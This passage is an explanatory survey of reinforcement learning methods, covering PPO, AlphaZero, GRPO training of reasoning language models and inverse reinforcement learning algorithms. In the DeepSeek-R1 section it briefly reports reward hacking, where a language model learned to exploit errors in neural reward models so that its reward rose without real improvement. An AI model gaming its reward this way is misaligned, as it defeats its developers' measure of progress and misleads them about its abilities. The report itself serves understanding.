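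To find out how often the triad causes harm, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings and three runs of each. Rewards were at most 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. The estimates never grew without limit, but with plain Q-learning they exceeded 100 in 61 per cent of runs, often passing a million before they came back down. Target networks made this much rarer, though in the two-state example they only slow the divergence. Larger networks made it more common, which was surprising because a more flexible network should behave more like a table. The theory shows that divergence is possible but does not predict when it will occur, and the experiment covers only DQN variants on Atari games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that on-policy learning does not fully protect against divergence either.

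### Actor–critic methods and proximal policy optimisation

An actor–critic method in deep RL uses one network as the policy (the actor) and usually a second to estimate the value of each state (the critic). The actor's update depends on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

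Collecting experience is expensive, so it is tempting to make many updates with the same batch. But the batch describes the behaviour of the policy that collected it, and the more the policy changes, the less reliable the estimated advantages are. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observe that repeated updates often change the policy so much that they ruin it. Their method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive for large changes. Let ρ be the new probability of the action divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximises the average of

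min [ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ],

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range by the nearest end of it. (This ε has nothing to do with random exploration.)

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the tired worker rested with probability 0.5 under the old policy. If resting has a positive advantage, raising its probability to 0.6 increases the objective, but raising it further does not. If resting has a negative advantage, lowering its probability increases the objective only down to 0.4. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If resting has a negative advantage but its probability has risen to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so lowering the probability still increases the objective.

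Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task. The results on 49 Atari games were less clear. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, on 30 games. Over the last 100 episodes, a more complicated method called ACER won on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO was also simple to implement.

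### AlphaZero: learning combined with search

PPO and DQN choose an action by running a network once. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, uses its network to guide a search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction v of the result.

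Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that it has tried less often. The number of simulations devoted to each move then determines a new set of probabilities, q, from which the program picks its move. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

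(z − v)² − Σ q(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the predicted result closer to the real one, the second moves the network's probabilities p towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. This is much like policy iteration. The search improves on the network's policy, and training then builds the improvement into the network, which makes the next search better.

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and won 60 of 100 games of Go against its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it had to be more selective about which positions it examined. Training it still took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

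AlphaZero belongs under both planning and RL because its search uses the known rules to look ahead and its network learns from the results of sampled games.

### Language models and group relative policy optimisation

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is already a policy. Developers first used RL mainly to make models more helpful, with PPO and a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code instead of a reward model scoring it. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason RL became central to "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1,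 which write out long solutions before they answer.

PPO is awkward here because of its critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the critic is often as large as the language model itself, and it has to stay in memory. It is also hard to train, since the reward usually arrives only after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question:

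1. Sample a group of G answers to one question from the current model.
2. Give each answer i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if the checker finds it correct and 0 if not.
3. Compute the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Assign Aᵢ to every token of answer i, and update the model with PPO's clipped objective.
5. Include a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference model.

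Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and each of the others is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4], or about 0.433. The advantages are 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. (A program that divides by 3 instead of 4 in the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable, including those in any unnecessary or mistaken steps, and the tokens of the wrong answers less probable, including those in any good steps.

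If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each correct one gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). With one correct answer in 16, that is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing except the penalty. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.) The number of samples therefore matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per question than PPO does.

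The group mean is a baseline like the one in REINFORCE, except that it includes the answer's own reward and so depends on the action. This is harmless because rᵢ minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the mean reward of the other answers. With four answers, the update is three quarters of what it would be if the baseline left out the answer's own reward. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the update more, since it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward.

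### Training on checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to a large language model that had been trained only to predict text. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. This phase used no worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 updates used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

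On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems R1-Zero solved with a single answer rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Later models have done far better. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and it checked earlier steps and changed approach more often. It was not directly rewarded for length or checking, so it must have learned to do these things because they led to correct answers more often.

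R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, the company alternated RL with supervised training on selected answers, and added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward made performance slightly worse but the text more readable. The details of GRPO also vary a good deal. R1's first RL stage used ε = 10, where PPO typically uses 0.2, so a probability had to rise to 11 times its old value before clipping applied, and clipping did not limit how far it could fall.

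The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, the language model learned to exploit their errors. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up without the improvement it is meant to measure. They did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer. But in the last RL stage they used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to hacking. A checker for mathematics is harder to fool, but it can still accept a correct final answer reached by unsound reasoning.

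### In what sense this training is an MDP

There are at least three ways to fit this kind of training to the definition of an MDP:

| What counts as an action | State | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | The question | The episode ends | The checker's score |
| Each token | The question and the text so far | The token joins the text | Zero until the last token |
| Each token or message of an agent with tools | Partly hidden; the model sees its own text and the tools' output | The tools and the outside world respond | Usually a score at the end |

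If the whole answer counts as one action, the problem is a bandit with a different starting state for each question. DeepSeek-R1's published formula has this form, because it uses the probability ratio of the complete answer. There are far too many possible answers for any method that has to try them all.

If each token is an action, text generation is an MDP with deterministic transitions, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The state contains the whole history, so the Markov property holds automatically and the model can reach each state by only one path. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) studies MDPs of this shape, called tree MDPs, in card and board games. No state recurs within an answer, so learning depends on the network's ability to generalize from one text to another.

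With a single undiscounted reward at the end, a basic policy gradient gives the same update whether the whole answer or each token is treated as an action. This is because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The updates can differ when probability ratios are clipped, as in PPO. If training has made each token in a 1,000-token answer 0.1 per cent more probable, every token's ratio is 1.001, well within PPO's usual limits, but the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. DeepSeekMath clips each token's ratio separately. Treating tokens as actions also makes it possible to reward intermediate steps, which DeepSeekMath tried as well. Each token's advantage was then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps still to come.

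Tool use adds uncertainty. Suppose a model sends a query to a search engine and processes the results before it answers. The results can't be known in advance, and the model never has access to the engine's whole database, so part of the state is hidden and the problem is a partially observable MDP. As with the Atari games, the full history of text and results can serve as the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, now with random transitions. But if the history grows too long and the program drops the oldest part, the remaining text may no longer contain everything relevant.

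*CriticSearch* (2025) describes a search agent trained with GRPO. The text from the search engine is masked out during training, so only the tokens that the model wrote contribute to the gradient. The policy gradient requires this because the search engine's response is part of the transition, and transition probabilities drop out of the formula.

All three descriptions need two qualifications. First, the reward in an MDP depends only on the state and the action, but the penalty for departing from the reference model depends on the policy's own probabilities, so GRPO maximises an MDP's return plus a further term. Second, when a program checks the answers, the developer knows both the transitions and the reward exactly, and RL serves as a way of planning by sampling in a problem far too large for value iteration.

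### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work on whether the range of problems a model can solve shrinks, expands or does both. DeepSeek-R1 supports the first view, arguing that RL without human examples can lead to new ways of reasoning. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), calls RL "a pivotal driving force for advancing model reasoning to its limits", which is compatible with either view.

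The rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent doesn't settle whether training taught the model to solve new problems, because it measures single attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its rate to 90 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. The way GRPO works is another reason for doubt. If the model finds a solution once in a million attempts, a group of 16 answers will almost never contain it, and the model learns nothing from the question.

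But small improvements can add up to something that looks new. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in a trillion. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the chance becomes 1.5 per cent, and GRPO has some correct solutions to learn from. The model could already do each step before this training but would in practice never have solved the whole problem, so part of the disagreement is about what to call an ability.

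An experiment in DeepSeekMath gives some support to the idea that repeated training does more than pick out the original model's best answers. It compared two ways of training a small model on correct answers only. In one, the answers all came from the original model, and in the other they came from the model as it improved. Both versions performed similarly early on, but the one trained on fresh answers was later clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The improving model evidently produced useful answers that were missing from the original sample, though the original model might also have found them with enough attempts. A more direct test is to give the original and trained models the same large number of attempts at each problem and see whether the trained one solves any that the original never does.

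## Inverse reinforcement learning and its main algorithms

The methods described so far all start with a reward, such as a game score, a checker's verdict or a worker's pay. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an unknown reward function from behaviour. The observer knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and usually the transition probabilities, and has either the demonstrator's complete policy or a record of the states she visited and the actions she took.

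Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They envisaged using these methods to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what an animal or other natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that "inverse reinforcement learning" refers to both the problem and the class of methods, as "reinforcement learning" does.

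### Copying behaviour or inferring its reward

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning with states as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct outputs. A clone of the worker would learn "work when rested, rest when tired" and nothing about her pay. Behavioural cloning doesn't require transition probabilities or the assumption that she acts sensibly. But one mistake may take the clone to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and may make more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a mistake at any step can lead to mistakes at all later steps.

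Cloning also fails when the environment changes. Suppose the worker moves to a job with the same pay, where a day off cures her tiredness only one time in five. Her best policy is now to work every day, because working when tired is worth 40 and taking one day off first is worth about 38. A clone would go on resting, whereas an agent that knew her reward function could solve the new MDP. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the whole field of RL rests on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

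The terms "apprenticeship learning" and "imitation learning" overlap with IRL. Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for any learning from an expert, which makes it a synonym of imitation learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for imitation learning that infers a reward as a step towards learning a policy. The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes apprenticeship learning from behavioral cloning and from IRL, whose goal is the reward itself.

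The other term is inverse optimal control, which goes back to a 1964 paper by the control theorist Rudolf Kálmán on systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) treats it as another name for IRL. Bajgar and colleagues agree that the problem is essentially the same, but note that the two research communities have been somewhat separate and use different methods.

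### What optimal behaviour rules out

An observer sees the worker work when rested and rest when tired, and assumes that she acts optimally. The observer knows everything about her job except x, her pay for working when tired. She never earns x under her policy, so the policy's values are 68.97 when rested and 62.07 when tired, whatever x is. Working for one tired day and then returning to her policy would be worth x + 0.9 × 62.07 = x + 55.86. She rests instead, which is worth 62.07, so x can be at most 62.07 − 55.86, or about 6.2.

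Her behaviour sets only an upper limit on the value, so it is compatible with 0 and −100 as well as the true value of 4.

Ng and Russell state the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P₁ the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

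(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of the policy's values, obtained by solving its Bellman equations. The condition therefore requires the average value of the next state to be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* give a one-step proof. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the reward cancels when actions are compared, leaving only the value of the next state. Rewards that depend on the action, as the worker's do, stay in the comparison.

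The condition gives one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because every policy is then optimal. To choose among the many rewards that fit, Ng and Russell maximise

Σ over s of [ Q(s, π(s)) − the largest Q(s, a) of any other action ] − λ Σ over s of |R(s)|,

subject to the inequalities and to a limit on the size of each reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the first sum favours rewards that clearly distinguish the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives, and the second favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

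Ng and Russell present these preferences as heuristics, and the worker example shows why they are only that. If x is again the only unknown, the gap between resting and working when tired is 6.2 − x, so the programme maximises −x − λ|x| plus a constant. The solution is the lowest x allowed when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1, and no λ gives 4.

The assumption of perfect optimality is also fragile. If the worker rests on some tired days and works on others, both actions must be optimal, which is true only at x = 6.2, where she is indifferent. But the method takes little computation when the observer knows the whole policy, since it solves one linear programme and no RL problem. For recorded behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed a third algorithm that alternates between guessing a reward and solving the resulting RL problem. Most later methods also solve RL problems repeatedly in this way.

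### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, without trying to recover the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ, where φ might record whether a car has just hit another one or which lane it is in. A policy's expected return is then w · μ, where μ is the vector of expected discounted totals of each feature, called the policy's feature expectations. If two policies have nearly the same μ, their returns are nearly the same for every w. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator, even if the weights are unknown.

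The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights for which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, either a person picks a policy from the list, or the agent picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average μ close to the demonstrator's.

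In the worker example, the two features are "works when rested" and "works when tired", and she starts rested. Her own policy has feature expectations of 6.90 and 0, while working every day has 1.82 and 8.18. If the algorithm starts from working every day, the weights that best separate the two policies are proportional to the difference in feature expectations, 5.08 and −8.18. The optimal policy for these weights is hers, so the algorithm stops after one round. But when the weights are scaled to give rested work a reward of 10, tired work gets −16 instead of its true reward of 4. In the new job, where days off seldom help, an agent with this reward would keep resting, as the clone did, so matching behaviour in one environment is not enough to transfer the task to another.

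Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most proportional to

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × ln( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ),

where k is the number of features. They also prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

recorded runs are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Neither bound depends on the number of states. With two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 (where the highest possible return is 10) and a 95 per cent chance of success, the second formula gives 1,753 runs.

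Their experiments needed far fewer. In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style, judging by eye. The "nice" style avoided collisions, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. The theory does not guarantee that such weights are right, though most of them made intuitive sense.

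The demonstrator only has to try to maximise a weighted sum of the features. If she doesn't succeed, the algorithm is guaranteed only to do about as well as she does. Most of the computation goes into solving a complete RL problem in each round.

### Boltzmann-rational choice and Bayesian IRL

A probabilistic model of the demonstrator can allow for mistakes. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

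P(a | s) = exp(Q∗(s, a)/σ) / Σ over a′ of exp(Q∗(s, a′)/σ).

The number σ is called the temperature, a term from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used the same formula for the energies of particles. As σ approaches zero, the demonstrator becomes optimal, and as σ grows, her choices become uniformly random. Many papers write β for 1/σ.

With a temperature of 1, the tired worker compares 62.07 for resting with 59.86 for working. The difference is 2.21, so she rests with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.21), or about 90 per cent. When she is rested, the difference is 6.90 in favour of working, and she takes an unnecessary day off only about once in 1,000 days, because mistakes become less likely as the value they lose increases.

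This makes mistakes informative. Suppose the reward for working while tired is either 4 or 6. An optimal worker would always rest when tired in both cases, so observing her could not show which reward is correct. A Boltzmann-rational worker would rest on 90 per cent of tired days if the reward is 4 and on 55 per cent if it is 6. If the two values start out equally likely and she rests on nine tired days out of ten, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the reward is 4 to 95 per cent.

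Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir turned this reasoning into Bayesian IRL in 2007. It starts from a prior p(r), a probability for every reward function before any data, and computes

p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × Π P(a | s),

where the product runs over all recorded choices. The result is a distribution over rewards, which shows how uncertain the observer should be, instead of a single answer. There is usually no exact formula for it, so the original algorithm draws samples by a random walk. It makes a small change to the current reward, solves the MDP again to get the new Q-values, and accepts the change if that makes the reward more probable. If the change makes it less probable, the algorithm still accepts it some of the time. Over many steps, it visits each reward in proportion to its probability.

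Solving an MDP at every step takes a lot of computation, which for a long time limited Bayesian IRL to small problems. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir used the Bayesian approach to show that Ng and Russell's earlier method amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours reward values of zero.

The model assumes that the demonstrator knows the optimal Q-values and errs only when she acts on them. The observer also needs to know the temperature, σ. If the worker rests on 90 per cent of tired days, an observer who assumes that σ is 1 infers that her pay for tired work is 4.0, while one who assumes that σ is 2 infers 1.8.

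### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different policies can match a demonstrator's feature expectations, including random mixtures of policies that look nothing like her behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so this is the choice that adds the least to what the data require. When transitions are deterministic, the solution gives every complete path τ a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

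P(τ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Σ over τ′ of exp(θ · φ(τ′)),

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path and θ contains the reward weights. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood gives the same answer. The logarithm of P(τ) is θ · φ(τ) minus the logarithm of the sum, and its gradient with respect to θ is

φ(τ) − Σ over τ′ of P(τ′)φ(τ′).

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature total minus the total expected under the model. If the worker works while tired less often than the model predicts, gradient ascent lowers the weight on working while tired. At the maximum, the gradient is zero, so the two totals are equal.

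Each update of the weights θ takes two passes through the MDP. A backward pass uses a variant of value iteration to compute the policy for the current weights. A forward pass then follows that policy to find how often it visits each state. Both passes need the transition probabilities and a list of all the states.

To see the difference from Bayesian IRL, suppose a driver can either stay on a motorway or turn off into a district and choose between two streets, and all three routes are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational driver, as in Bayesian IRL, sees two equal options at the first junction, so she takes the motorway half the time and each street a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. That seems reasonable if the streets are distinct routes, but less so if they just pass on either side of the same square.

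Random transitions need a correction, which Ziebart and colleagues supplied in 2010. The original formula counts lucky outcomes as if the agent had chosen them, which makes the model risk-seeking. Their maximum causal entropy method counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Its values satisfy a "soft" Bellman equation, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum:

V(s) = σ ln Σ over a of exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

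The policy is the Boltzmann formula with these soft Q-values in place of Q∗. By 2022 this was the most popular formulation of IRL, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the worker, the three models of a demonstrator predict the following shares of tired days spent resting, with σ = 1:

| Pay for tired work | Optimal | Boltzmann, optimal Q-values | Boltzmann, soft Q-values |
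|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 77% | 73% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 42% |
| 7 | 0% | 11% | 10% |

The two probabilistic models make nearly the same predictions at a pay of 4 but not at 6, where the soft model predicts that she works on most days when she is tired, although resting is slightly better. It does so because it gives extra value to states in which several actions are almost equally good. At a pay of 6, being tired is such a state, but being rested is not, because working is then far better than resting.

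### The same model in economics

Economists had derived almost the same equations two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's theory of one-off choices, such as how to travel to work, to choices with lasting consequences, the subject of a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rust's model adds a random term to the reward to represent the part of the state that only the person choosing can see. The reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), and the person knows ε(a) before choosing.

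Rust assumed that each ε(a) is independent from day to day and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The Boltzmann formula, which economists call the logit, then gives the exact probability that Q(s, a) + ε(a) is the largest of all the options. The average value of the best option is exactly σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). Substituting this average into the Bellman equation gives the soft version above.

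RL researchers derived these equations in a third way. Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017, gives the agent a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring. The agent maximises the discounted sum of r + σH, where H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is the entropy of its policy. The update is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, except that the soft value replaces the maximum.

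Rawat and Rust explain why an agent that likes randomness behaves identically to an optimal agent with hidden rewards. When a person takes action a, the hidden reward ε(a) averages −σ ln π(a | s), which is larger for rarer actions because they need an unusually large hidden reward to be chosen. With σ = 1, the average is 2.3 for an action the person takes a tenth of the time and 0.1 for one taken nine tenths of the time. Averaged over all the actions the person takes, the hidden reward is σH, which is the entropy bonus. The economic reading also explains why states with close alternatives have extra value, since a person in such a state can easily switch when a hidden reward favors another action.

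Bayesian IRL and dynamic discrete choice interpret behaviour differently even when they produce the same numbers. If the tired worker works one day in ten, Bayesian IRL treats that day as a mistake, while dynamic discrete choice treats it as the right decision for a reason the observer cannot see. Someone acting on her behalf would have reason to prevent such days under the first interpretation and to leave them alone under the second. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. This doubt favours hidden reasons over a taste for randomness as an explanation, but does not rule out mistakes.

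The two fields also use rewards for different purposes. IRL researchers mostly use them to train agents, while economists use them to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then computed what would happen if the tax were lower. They found that combining a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions from cars and leave most citizens better off.

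### Adversarial methods

Maximum-entropy IRL in its original form cannot handle a robot arm or a video game, which have too many states to list. Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) made it practical for such problems. The method represents the reward with a neural network, estimates the gradient from sampled runs, and improves the policy only a little between reward updates instead of solving the whole RL problem each time.

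In the same year Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One is the learner's policy π. The other, the discriminator D, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust D to tell the demonstrator's data from the learner's, by increasing the average of ln D on the former and of ln(1 − D) on the latter.
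2. Use RL to adjust π so that D mistakes its actions for the demonstrator's, with a bonus for entropy.

The best possible discriminator is D = d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner take a given action in a given state. If the learner works when tired three times as often as the demonstrator, D is ¼, and the learner gets a lower reward for it than for anything the two do equally often.

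GAIL needs no transition probabilities and no particular model of the demonstrator's mistakes, since it copies whatever she does. However, it needs a lot of interaction with the environment or a simulator, and training can be unstable. It also returns no useful reward function, because D is ½ everywhere once the learner matches the demonstrator. Even before that, the reward from D depends on how often people reach each state, and therefore on the transitions of the training environment.

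Adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, tries to separate the reward from those transitions. It builds the discriminator from

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), with D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

The network g is meant to learn the reward, and h the value of each state. In the discounted sum of f over a run, the h terms cancel except for the one at the start, so they don't affect which policy is best. This means h can absorb effects of the transitions that might otherwise end up in g. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk and then lost the use of two legs. A robot trained with GAIL failed completely, while one that retrained on the reward from AIRL found a new way to crawl.

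The proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The worker's problem violates both conditions. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, relaxed these conditions in a model of people reading serialised fiction. In their model, a reader can always stop, and stopping has a reward of zero, which fixes the scale for the other rewards. They then included the chapters' text in the state to estimate how pricing would affect reading.

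### Avoiding the inner loop

Most of these methods repeatedly solve or partly solve an RL problem for rewards that they will soon discard. The work is unnecessary if the algorithm estimates Q-values first, because the Bellman equation is easy to use in reverse:

r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′).

For the tired worker, 59.86 − 0.9 × 62.07 gives her pay of 4 in one step, whereas calculating Q-values from pay took many rounds of value iteration. In 1993, Hotz and Miller gave economists a related shortcut that uses observed choice frequencies instead of solving the MDP repeatedly. If the worker rests on 90 per cent of tired days, the difference between her two Q-values is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, or about 2.2.

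In one of several recent methods that build on this idea, Bajgar and colleagues train a network to output a probability distribution over the optimal Q-values, from which the distribution over rewards follows. On 100 small random grids, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method. The resulting policies scored 71 on a scale where random play is 0 and optimal play is 100, while a much slower sampling method scored 75. Bajgar and colleagues' method is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of Space Invaders, it averaged 701 points, against 597 for behavioural cloning and 740 for IQ-Learn, which gives no measure of uncertainty. The Atari demonstrators were RL agents that chose their actions by the Boltzmann formula, so these results do not show how well the method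 learns from human demonstrations.

Rawat and Rust review other algorithms from economics and machine learning. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) apply temporal-difference learning to recorded choices, so they do not need to estimate transition probabilities. GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues (2025), trains one network for the Q-values and another for the expected value of the next state. It provably converges to the right answer if the reward of one action in each state is already known and certain other assumptions hold. Oğuz and Bray (2026) report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold from reformulating the Bellman equation.

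Rawat and Rust warn that methods without a transition model still assume that the demonstrator expected the recorded transitions. If she misjudged the consequences of her actions, the error distorts her estimated reward.

### Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL to date infers drivers' route preferences. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues treat each road segment as a state and each turn as an action, which gives an MDP with 200 million states. They trained their models on 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million. The final model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years.

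Inferring a reward has a practical advantage here because one reward per turn works for every destination, whereas a cloned policy would need a different set of choices for each. Google can compute the rewards in advance, then use a fast route-finding program to choose routes.

The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the share of car trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent, but this figure covers only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available.

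The study also compared the main families of algorithms on the same data. Margin-based methods need less computation than maximum-entropy IRL because they only have to find the best route for each estimate of the reward, rather than account for every possible route. With the largest reward model, the margin-based method matched 46.8 per cent of car trips in the nine areas, Bayesian IRL (in a version that looks only for the most probable reward) 49.9 per cent and maximum-entropy IRL 50.1 per cent. A new hybrid, which accounts for all routes over the next few turns and uses only the best route after that, reached 50.3 per cent. With a limit of ten turns, it also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but the difference in accuracy is too small to be much evidence for that.

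Maximum-entropy IRL was also unstable when the cost of a turn was close to zero. If every junction offers two ways onward and each costs less than ln 2 (about 0.69), every extra turn doubles the number of routes but cuts the weight of each by less than half, so the weights of all the routes add up to infinity.

The form of the reward made more difference than the choice among the probabilistic methods. These are the hybrid's results for cars in the nine areas:

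| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
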